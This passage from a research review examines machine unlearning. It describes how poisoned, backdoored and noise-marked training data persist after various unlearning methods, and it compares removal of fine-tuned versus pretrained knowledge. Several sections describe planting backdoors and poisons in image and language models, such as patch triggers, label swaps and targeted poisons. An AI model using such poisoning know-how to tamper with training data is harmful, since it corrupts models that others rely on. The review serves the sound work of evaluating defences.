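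| NegGrad+ or gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Retrained without the poisons | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Gradient descent recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy in the first column and 87% in the second. CFk and EUk left the model less accurate than before unlearning, and NegGrad+ and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance. SCRUB recovered at least half of the lost accuracy in both columns, so Pawelczyk and colleagues' statement that it "completely fails" against this poison seems too harsh.

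Targeted poisons make the image model misclassify one chosen image, or the language model misclassify reviews that contain a chosen word, without lowering overall accuracy. Gradient descent usually failed to remove these poisons' effects, even though it had repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poisons. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect from the image model, but accuracy fell by well over 10%.

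Targeted poisons are also unreliable as planted ground truth. When the researchers tried to poison the image model's answers for 100 randomly chosen images, the attack failed for about 71% of them before any unlearning. Those images could not be used to test unlearning because there was no effect to remove.

### Measuring the trace of random noise

The third kind of poison was new. It has no noticeable effect on what the model does, but leaves a trace that the researchers can measure precisely. The procedure has five steps:

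1. Pick some training images at random and add a different pattern of Gaussian noise to each, keeping a record of every pattern.
2. Train the model on the altered data.
3. For each altered image, take the clean original and compute the gradient, which describes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel.
4. Measure how closely this gradient lines up with the noise added to that image.
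5. Run the unlearning method on the altered images, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

If ξ is the noise pattern, ε its standard deviation and g the gradient, the score for one image is

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖),

where g · ξ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖g‖ is the length of g. For example, with two pixels, a gradient of (3, 4), noise of (1, 0.5) and ε = 1, the score is (3 + 2)/5 = 1.

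If the model never saw the noise, g does not depend on ξ, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a single score of 1 is unremarkable. Training on the noise shifts the mean. The average score over many images therefore shows whether the model still carries a trace of the noise.

In one case, Pawelczyk and colleagues added noise to 750 CIFAR-10 images, then used noisy gradient descent to unlearn it. The average score was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so unlearning removed only about a third of the trace. For noise not used in training, the average was 0.013 from zero. The standard error for 750 images is 1/√750, or about 0.037, so the remaining trace was more than six standard errors from zero.

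The trace is clear across the altered images as a group but faint in any one image. An auditor could try to tell which images the model was trained on, accepting false alarms on 1% of the others. With the shifts above, the auditor would identify about 2.4% of the altered images before unlearning and 1.8% afterwards. If the trace were gone, the auditor would identify 1%.

Most of the eight methods appeared to work well on a standard membership-inference test, the kind most evaluations of unlearning use, but the test could hardly have detected a failure. Even before unlearning, it did little better than guessing at low false-alarm rates.

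The Gaussian test is also practical because researchers know the correct result without retraining a model. The test takes about half a minute for the ResNet, whereas making a set of indiscriminate poisons takes about a week. For text, the researchers add the noise to the numbers that represent the words.

No method removed the trace completely while keeping the model accurate, and a method's success with one model did not reliably predict its success with the other. Noisy gradient descent came closest on images and kept accuracy high, but on film reviews it lowered accuracy by about 10%. SCRUB reduced the trace well in the language model.

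### Why the poisons persist

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why unlearning methods fail to remove poisons. Poisons may move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, too far for a method with 10% of the original compute to reverse. They may also move the weights in directions that ordinary examples hardly affect, in which case further training on clean data would do little to reverse the change, however long it went on.

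The researchers tested both ideas on simple regression models built on features from a ResNet-18. Each model has a single best solution, so they could measure exactly how far and in what direction the poison moved it. Removing poisons required a much larger shift than removing random clean images, in a direction nearly at right angles to the one that training on clean data would take.

This is reasonable evidence for regression models, but a full network could behave differently. The second explanation also doesn't fit all the results. If clean data could not reverse the effects of poisoning, gradient descent should not have recovered at least 80% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisons.

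### Simple backdoors are easier to remove

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods and got a more encouraging result for backdoors. They put a small patch in the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled these images as class 0, and then had each method unlearn all 5,000. Most methods removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. The exceptions were L-CODEC, FCS, MSG, CT and NIU. After FCS, for example, the model still labelled 35% of images with the patch as class 0.

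The baseline for backdoor success is about 10%, because one in ten test images really belongs to class 0 and a retrained model correctly labels about that many patched images as class 0. A model that never gave this answer would have lost the ability to recognise a whole class. L-CODEC made the model assign nearly every image to class 0, so accuracy was 10% and the backdoor's apparent success rate was near 100%.

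Li and colleagues also swapped the labels of some images between pairs of classes, and the ranking of methods changed. FCS and NIU were among the best methods against 2,500 swapped labels, although both had failed against the backdoor. ℓ₁-sparsity restored accuracy with 2,500 swapped labels, but the model still reproduced many of the wrong labels. With 5,000, it offered the best balance of accuracy and removal. Success against one poison, or one amount of it, therefore doesn't show that a method will work against another.

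SSD and SCRUB both removed the backdoor in this comparison, but neither fully removed the poisons that Pawelczyk and colleagues used. They attribute SSD's mixed record to the more adversarial design of their own attacks. That may be true of the targeted poisons, but the Gaussian ones are just random noise. A more likely reason for the Gaussian result is that the test is more sensitive. It can detect a trace too weak to change any answer, while a backdoor test only counts wrong answers, so a model might pass the backdoor test and still fail the Gaussian one.

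### When only part of the poison is known

Developers who discover that someone has tampered with their data rarely find every altered example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study what unlearning can do when developers have found only some of them. Corrective unlearning aims to repair the model's answers on the affected inputs without lowering its accuracy elsewhere.

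They used two kinds of manipulation. One was a simple backdoor, a small white pattern in the corner of some images. The other, called interclass confusion, swapped the labels on half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images.

When developers know all of the manipulated data, retraining without it gives the best result. But knowing 80% of it was not enough, even when the manipulated images made up only 1% of the training data. In CIFAR-10, that is 500 of 50,000 images, so 100 remain after the known ones are deleted, and retraining on data that includes them plants the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data, which is also 100 images. Methods that imitate retraining have the same weakness, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free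 Unlearning* (2026) describes the task as harder when a smaller share of the manipulated data is known.

Unlike retraining, SSD removed the backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned images, perhaps because those images were enough to identify the weights that respond to the pattern. However, overall accuracy dropped significantly, and SSD failed completely against interclass confusion. Swapped labels have no common pattern to isolate, and the model presumably needs the weights involved to recognise cats and dogs.

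### Removing data or removing a behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether SSD's result should count as successful unlearning. In April 2026, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argued that the field uses one word for two tasks. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and B all the examples in D that show a certain behaviour, of which S may be only a part. The two tasks aim at different models:

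untraining: a model trained on D without S
unlearning: a model trained on D without B.

They illustrate the difference with a model that recognises shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the data has several more circles but few stars. After untraining, the model still recognises circles, because it could have learned them from the remaining data, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it recognises neither shape.

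Yoon and colleagues (June 2026) make a similar distinction but would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing data. They still expect unlearning to affect behaviour through what they call derived capabilities, which are abilities or habits that a model gained from the forget set and applies beyond the examples in it. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to delete that data. Blocking the original questions is not enough if the model keeps a general skill in mathematics that a model retrained without the data would lack. If the retrained model would have the skill anyway, unlearning should leave it alone.

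Yoon and colleagues consider a poison an especially clear example of a derived capability, because it is designed to change behaviour, not to be memorised. They therefore regard poison tests as particularly informative about data deletion.

The main result of Pawelczyk and colleagues does not depend on the choice of words, because they put every poisoned example in the forget set, which made S and B the same. In that case, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, the two tasks are the same, so a method that leaves the poison's effect in place fails at both.

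When a developer knows about only part of a poison, removing the known data and removing the behaviour require opposite results. Suppose 500 images carry a backdoor and the developer knows about 50. A model retrained without those 50 still has the backdoor, so a method that removes data perfectly should leave it in place. SSD removed the backdoor, so it would have failed at that task. If the task is to remove the behaviour, SSD came closer to succeeding than retraining did, despite the loss of accuracy. Before using such a test, researchers therefore have to decide whether the standard is the retrained model or a model without the backdoor. The same question arises in Sommer and colleagues' test when two users choose similar marks. The company may have deleted one user's data correctly, but the model still responds to that user's mark because it was also trained on the other user's data.

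Researchers also disagree substantively about whether a retrained model can show that a behaviour was removed. Yoon and colleagues think it can't, because removing a behaviour usually depends on a policy about what the model should and should not do. Triantafillou and colleagues think a retrained model can serve as the standard here too, but they concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a behaviour, and that a few examples don't determine which behaviour is meant. This difficulty is serious for something like toxic language but much smaller for a planted backdoor, because the researchers who planted it know which examples they altered. They can train both reference models, one without the 50 known images and one without all 500, and report how close a method comes to each.

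Gaussian poisons avoid the problem because each noise pattern belongs to a single training image. The model can't learn the pattern from any other example, so deleting the image should remove the trace under either definition.

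## Is freshly planted knowledge easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining?

Studies that compared freshly planted knowledge with knowledge from pretraining found that the planted knowledge was easier to remove, but they don't show that its freshness was the reason. Facts from pretraining usually appear many times in the training data and alongside many other facts. Other experiments suggest that both the repetition and the presence of related facts make a fact harder to remove, regardless of when the model learned it.

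Most unlearning benchmarks test the removal of facts that researchers fine-tuned into the model just beforehand, such as TOFU's facts about invented authors. Developers working with real models will often need to remove knowledge learned in pretraining instead. If freshly planted facts are easier to remove, these benchmarks make unlearning methods look better than they are.

### Real and invented faces and landmarks

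Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, list eight earlier benchmarks for models that take both images and text. Six of them test only fine-tuned knowledge. For their own benchmark, GEMMU, they matched real people and landmarks with invented counterparts, such as an imaginary abbey. They fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks. Both models already had knowledge of the real people and landmarks.

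They then unlearned each set using negative preference optimisation (NPO) with the same settings. NPO lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, with smaller updates as the model forgets. On both models, accuracy on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The average over eight methods showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, because some methods removed very little and others severely damaged the model.

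Using the same settings for both sets doesn't guarantee a fair test, because results can depend heavily on the settings. Chew and colleagues found that a method called RMU clearly beat another called KL Min at one learning rate and lost to it by a wide margin at a rate five times higher. However, they chose each method's settings using real concepts and reused them for the invented ones, so poor tuning for real knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

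The pairs also differ in more than when the model learned them. A famous landmark appears in many pretraining documents, often next to facts about its city and country, whereas the model saw the invented abbey only in a small fine-tuning set. Chew and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, both to plant the invented items and to unlearn. A LoRA update may be especially good at reversing another LoRA update, and the researchers acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results.

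### A lower limit on the cost of forgetting

How quickly a model forgets the target knowledge matters less than how much removing it damages everything else the model has learned. Chew and colleagues argue mathematically that this damage is unavoidable for pretrained knowledge but avoidable for fine-tuned knowledge.

Let θ₀ be the weights of the original pretrained model and θᵤ the weights after unlearning. Let T(θ) measure how well a model knows the target and H(θ) how well it knows other things. Forgetting succeeds when T falls to a threshold τ or below. For pretrained knowledge, the required fall and the cost are

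γ = T(θ₀) − τ
cost = H(θ₀) − H(θᵤ).

The original model never had the fine-tuned knowledge, so restoring its weights, θ₀, removes that knowledge without losing any of the model's original abilities.

For pretrained knowledge, the argument needs three assumptions about models close to θ₀:

1. T changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move.
2. The slope of H at θ₀ is at most ε, so a small move can improve other knowledge only slowly.
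3. A move of length d, in any direction, leaves H at least μd²/2 below what its slope at θ₀ would predict.

By the first assumption, the weights must move a distance of at least γ/K. By the other two, a move of length d costs at least μd²/2 − εd. Together these give

cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − εγ/K,

which is positive as long as ε is less than μγ/(2K). For example, if γ = 0.5, K = 1, μ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the weights must move by at least 0.5, and the cost is at least 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

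The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which implies that every large enough move damages other knowledge. That is close to assuming the conclusion. If the model stored a fact in weights that nothing else used, changing those weights would not damage other knowledge, and the assumption would be false. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and present the result as conditional on it.

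Restoring the old weights is also not a fair comparison, because the proof measures damage against the original model and so ignores anything useful the model learned in fine-tuning. In TOFU-style benchmarks, the model learns the retain set and the forget set in the same fine-tuning run, so restoring the old weights would erase both. If the three assumptions held around the fine-tuned model and damage were measured against that model, the same proof would show that removing fine-tuned knowledge also does some damage. The contrast between the two cases therefore arises because the proof's setup treats them differently. A developer who still has the old weights and is willing to use them also doesn't need an unlearning method.

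The argument is partly reasonable. A model without the fine-tuned facts exists nearby, and a method that roughly reverses the fine-tuning may land close to it. For pretrained knowledge, the equivalent is a retain model, which may be much further away.

Methods for removing real knowledge varied greatly in how much they damaged other knowledge. Chew and colleagues tested nine of them on real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, using new images and rephrased questions. GradDiff had the best balance on LLaVA. It cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images from 75% to 4% for the targets, but also from 72% to 48% for concepts the model should have kept. On Qwen, RMU cut accuracy on the same kind of questions from 89% to 2% for the targets and only from 87% to 84% for the concepts to be kept. However, accuracy on text-only questions about the targets barely fell, from 86% to 84%.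 The model could no longer answer from a picture but still knew the facts, so RMU had limited the damage by removing only part of the target knowledge.

### Celebrities and invented people

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger difference in an earlier study, *PULSE*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 invented people and then unlearned 50 of them. For the pretrained case, they unlearned 20 of 45 celebrities whom the model already knew well. They used three methods, including NPO and gradient ascent.

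The model's accuracy on the targets fell both when the researchers removed knowledge of invented people and when they removed knowledge of celebrities. Its score on MMBench, a general test of understanding images, fell by at most about 10% for the invented people but by more than 90% for the celebrities.

A loss of 90% means the model had largely stopped working, and the origin of the knowledge is only one possible reason. The two cases also differed in the number of people and in the retain set. Kawakami and colleagues mention using LoRA for the invented people but not for the celebrities, so the method may have changed far more weights when removing the celebrities. Their own results show that the choice of which weights to update matters. When they removed invented people by gradient ascent, updating both the language model and the layer that connects it to the image encoder lowered the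 MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1, while updating the language model alone lowered it to 48.8.

Removing fine-tuned knowledge could also badly damage the model. When Kawakami and colleagues unlearned the 50 invented people in five successive batches, the model lost almost all of its general ability, even though the facts were as fresh as before and only the procedure had changed. Like GEMMU, the experiment suggests that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove, but because the procedure matters so much, it is weak evidence about how much harder.

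### Known doses during pretraining

Both studies compare planted facts with natural ones, but neither measured how often the natural facts appeared in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) created a middle case in *HUBBLE* by inserting known texts during pretraining. The texts include book passages, court cases, chat logs, test questions and biographies of invented people. Each biography has details such as a birthplace, an email address and a random identity code.

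Wei and colleagues randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, and placed the copies between ordinary documents. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts. The eight main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with or without the inserted texts. The copies replaced only 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller training set and 0.016% in the larger one.

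This is the closest thing to a chemist's series of spikes at increasing concentrations, and it gives a dose-response curve. The table shows how well a model's loss (how badly it predicts a text) separates biographies that were inserted from ones that were not. The values are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of each biography | 8B model | 1B model | 8B model without the inserted texts |
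|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The last column is a blank, and its values are close to 0.5, as they should be.

In chemistry, a method's detection limit is the smallest amount it can reliably distinguish from a blank. If a value of about 0.9 counts as reliable, the limit here is about 16 copies in the 8B model and between 16 and 64 in the 1B model. This standard is lenient. If the losses in each group followed normal distributions of equal width, a tester who accepted false alarms on 1% of the uninserted biographies would detect about 30% of those with 16 copies and 1.4% of those with one copy, which is hardly more than the false-alarm rate.

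A single copy may still leave a trace that can be detected across many texts. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 texts in both the zero-copy and one-copy groups, which would give a standard error of at most about 0.013. The 8B model's value of 0.54 for biographies would then be about three standard errors above chance. For passages from little-known books, the value with one copy was also 0.54, but the model that had never seen them scored 0.52 on the same passages, so about half of the apparent effect was present without any insertion.

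The limit also depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss differed significantly at 4 copies, but word-for-word reproduction did not until 16. In the same model, prompting with the preceding part of a biography recovered the missing details with almost perfect accuracy at 16 copies, while prompting with only the name was much less successful.

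The blank was contaminated in one of the inserted test sets, which contains groups of questions that share their first sentence. Random assignment gave questions in the same group different doses. The models with insertions scored above 50% on questions they had supposedly never seen, whereas the models without insertions scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that this test set could not be used to study the effect of dose.

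### Corpus size and timing

In the 8B models, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the training set had 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues describe this as dilution, which suggests that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the rest of the training data. But the larger set also put more training between copies, which gave the model longer to forget each one, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

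To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The final model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised texts that appeared only in the last quarter more than texts spread throughout training. During training, memorisation rose while the texts kept appearing and faded after they stopped.

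Without repetition, knowledge in these models therefore grew weaker with age, unlike residues in soil, which become harder to extract as they get older. Knowledge that survives to the end of pretraining probably does so because the training data kept repeating it. However, this result concerns how well models remember texts, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether early or late insertions were easier to unlearn.

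### Unlearning the inserted texts

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, using book passages and biographies that each appeared 256 times in its training data. They tried to remove half of these texts and keep the other half. The goal was a model that behaved as if it had never been trained on the removed half but was otherwise unchanged. The version of the model trained without insertions showed how a model behaves when it hasn't been trained on these texts.

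None of three unlearning methods, each tried with many settings, reached the target. RMU and representation rerouting both disrupt the activations that unwanted texts produce, while SatImp gives some parts of the training loss more weight than others. All three made the model worse on the texts it should have kept and on similar texts it had never seen. SatImp came closest to the target. Using the texts to be kept as the retain set, instead of general Wikipedia text, did not change the overall pattern, and the other two methods did worse.

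This is good evidence that these methods cannot precisely remove texts repeated many times in pretraining. But no comparison model had learned the same texts through fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that pretraining made them harder to remove. Removing fine-tuned facts also commonly damages neighbouring knowledge. When Kawakami and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove some invented people, accuracy on image questions about the invented people they meant to keep fell from 70% to 15%.

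The test also used texts with 256 copies each, far more than the 64 at which detection of the biographies was already perfect. The same methods might do much better on texts with 4 or 16 copies, and the Hubble models could be used to test this.

### A training set with nothing natural in it

Even with Hubble, nobody can list everything else the model knows, so researchers have to estimate the damage to that knowledge from samples. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoid this by training a model only on invented facts in an invented vocabulary. Each fact has a subject, a relationship and a value. For example, (125, 2, 48) means that the value of relationship 2 for subject 125 is 48. In the basic version, 120,000 subjects have six relationships each, and the values are drawn at random from 400 possibilities. A model with 31 million parameters learned about 95% of these 720,000 facts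 after seeing each one 460 times.

Because the facts are independent and different kinds of item never share a token, the model can't infer one fact from another or from the wording. Researchers can also check any other fact after an edit. Iofinova and Alistarh found that changing one fact, or ten, did little damage to the rest. To make the model forget a whole relationship, they trained it to give the same value for every subject. This usually worked, but accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 70–80%. The drop is surprisingly large, since the model could have learned to give one fixed answer whenever that relationship came up.

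In a second version, two relationships always had the same value. Full fine-tuning removed the first but left the second almost untouched, so the removed value could still be inferred from the second. The unlearning would have looked successful on a benchmark that tested only the first relationship.

A third version had chains of facts, such as where Mary works, where her employer is located and therefore where Mary lives. Editing the first fact almost never changed the last. This may be due more to how the model had learned the facts than to the editing. The model could hold only 80,000 subjects in this version, which suggests that it had memorised many of the implied facts separately instead of working them out.

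Iofinova and Alistarh describe their approach as trading realism for precise measurement. Their simple sentences lack the synonyms, context and very unequal fact frequencies of real text. Still, the basic version shows that a fact learned in a model's initial training can be easy to overwrite. These facts were isolated by design, though, and real facts seldom are. Overwriting a fact also achieves less than removing it, because the old value may survive somewhere in the model.

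### Time, repetition or isolation?

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested the effect of repetition while holding the time of learning fixed. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, repeating the biographies of about a sixth of them ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about either the frequent or the rare group. In a model with 20 million parameters, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when asked to complete the original biographies, the model did about 20 percentage points better for the frequent group. Larger models showed the same pattern.

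Krishnan and colleagues also unlearned real facts from OLMo-7B, such as capital cities and who wrote particular books. The frequent facts, which appeared in the training data at least 100 times as often as the rare ones, were harder to remove. The effect of frequency is harder to isolate here than in the experiment with invented biographies, because a capital that appears very often is probably also connected to more of the model's other knowledge.

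The best evidence on whether isolated facts are easier to remove comes from a study in which all the facts were fine-tuned. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same facts about invented people either as separate sentences or within short biographies. Individual facts were much harder to remove when they shared a biography with facts that the model was meant to keep. Freshly planted facts can therefore still be hard to remove.

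Wu and colleagues also found that facts were easier to unlearn if the model had learned each one from three paraphrases instead of a single sentence. This seems to conflict with the finding that repetition makes removal harder. The reason is probably that they paraphrased the facts to be kept as well as the targets. If that made the kept facts harder to damage, the trade-off between forgetting the targets and damaging the kept facts would improve even if the targets were no easier to remove. Krishnan and colleagues, by contrast, repeated only one group of facts more often.

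Experiments that held the time of learning fixed therefore support both repetition and isolation as explanations. No comparable experiment shows that older knowledge is harder to remove. In GEMMU and PULSE, the pretrained facts were older, but they were presumably also more frequent and more connected. Hubble's timing runs held the texts and the number of copies fixed, and the older texts were memorized less strongly. Differences in tuning and procedure could explain much of the gap in PULSE, but probably not the gap in GEMMU.

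Fresh facts could still be easier to remove, whatever their content, because fine-tuning is a short and recent change to the weights that training in the opposite direction may undo. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the Hubble model without insertions on the inserted biographies until it predicts them as well as the model pretrained on them. They could then unlearn the biographies from both models, tuning the method separately for each, and compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting. Repeating this with 4, 16 and 64 copies would show how much the result depends on the number of copies. Wei and colleagues have released both models and all the inserted texts, so pretraining, the expensive part of the experiment, is already done.
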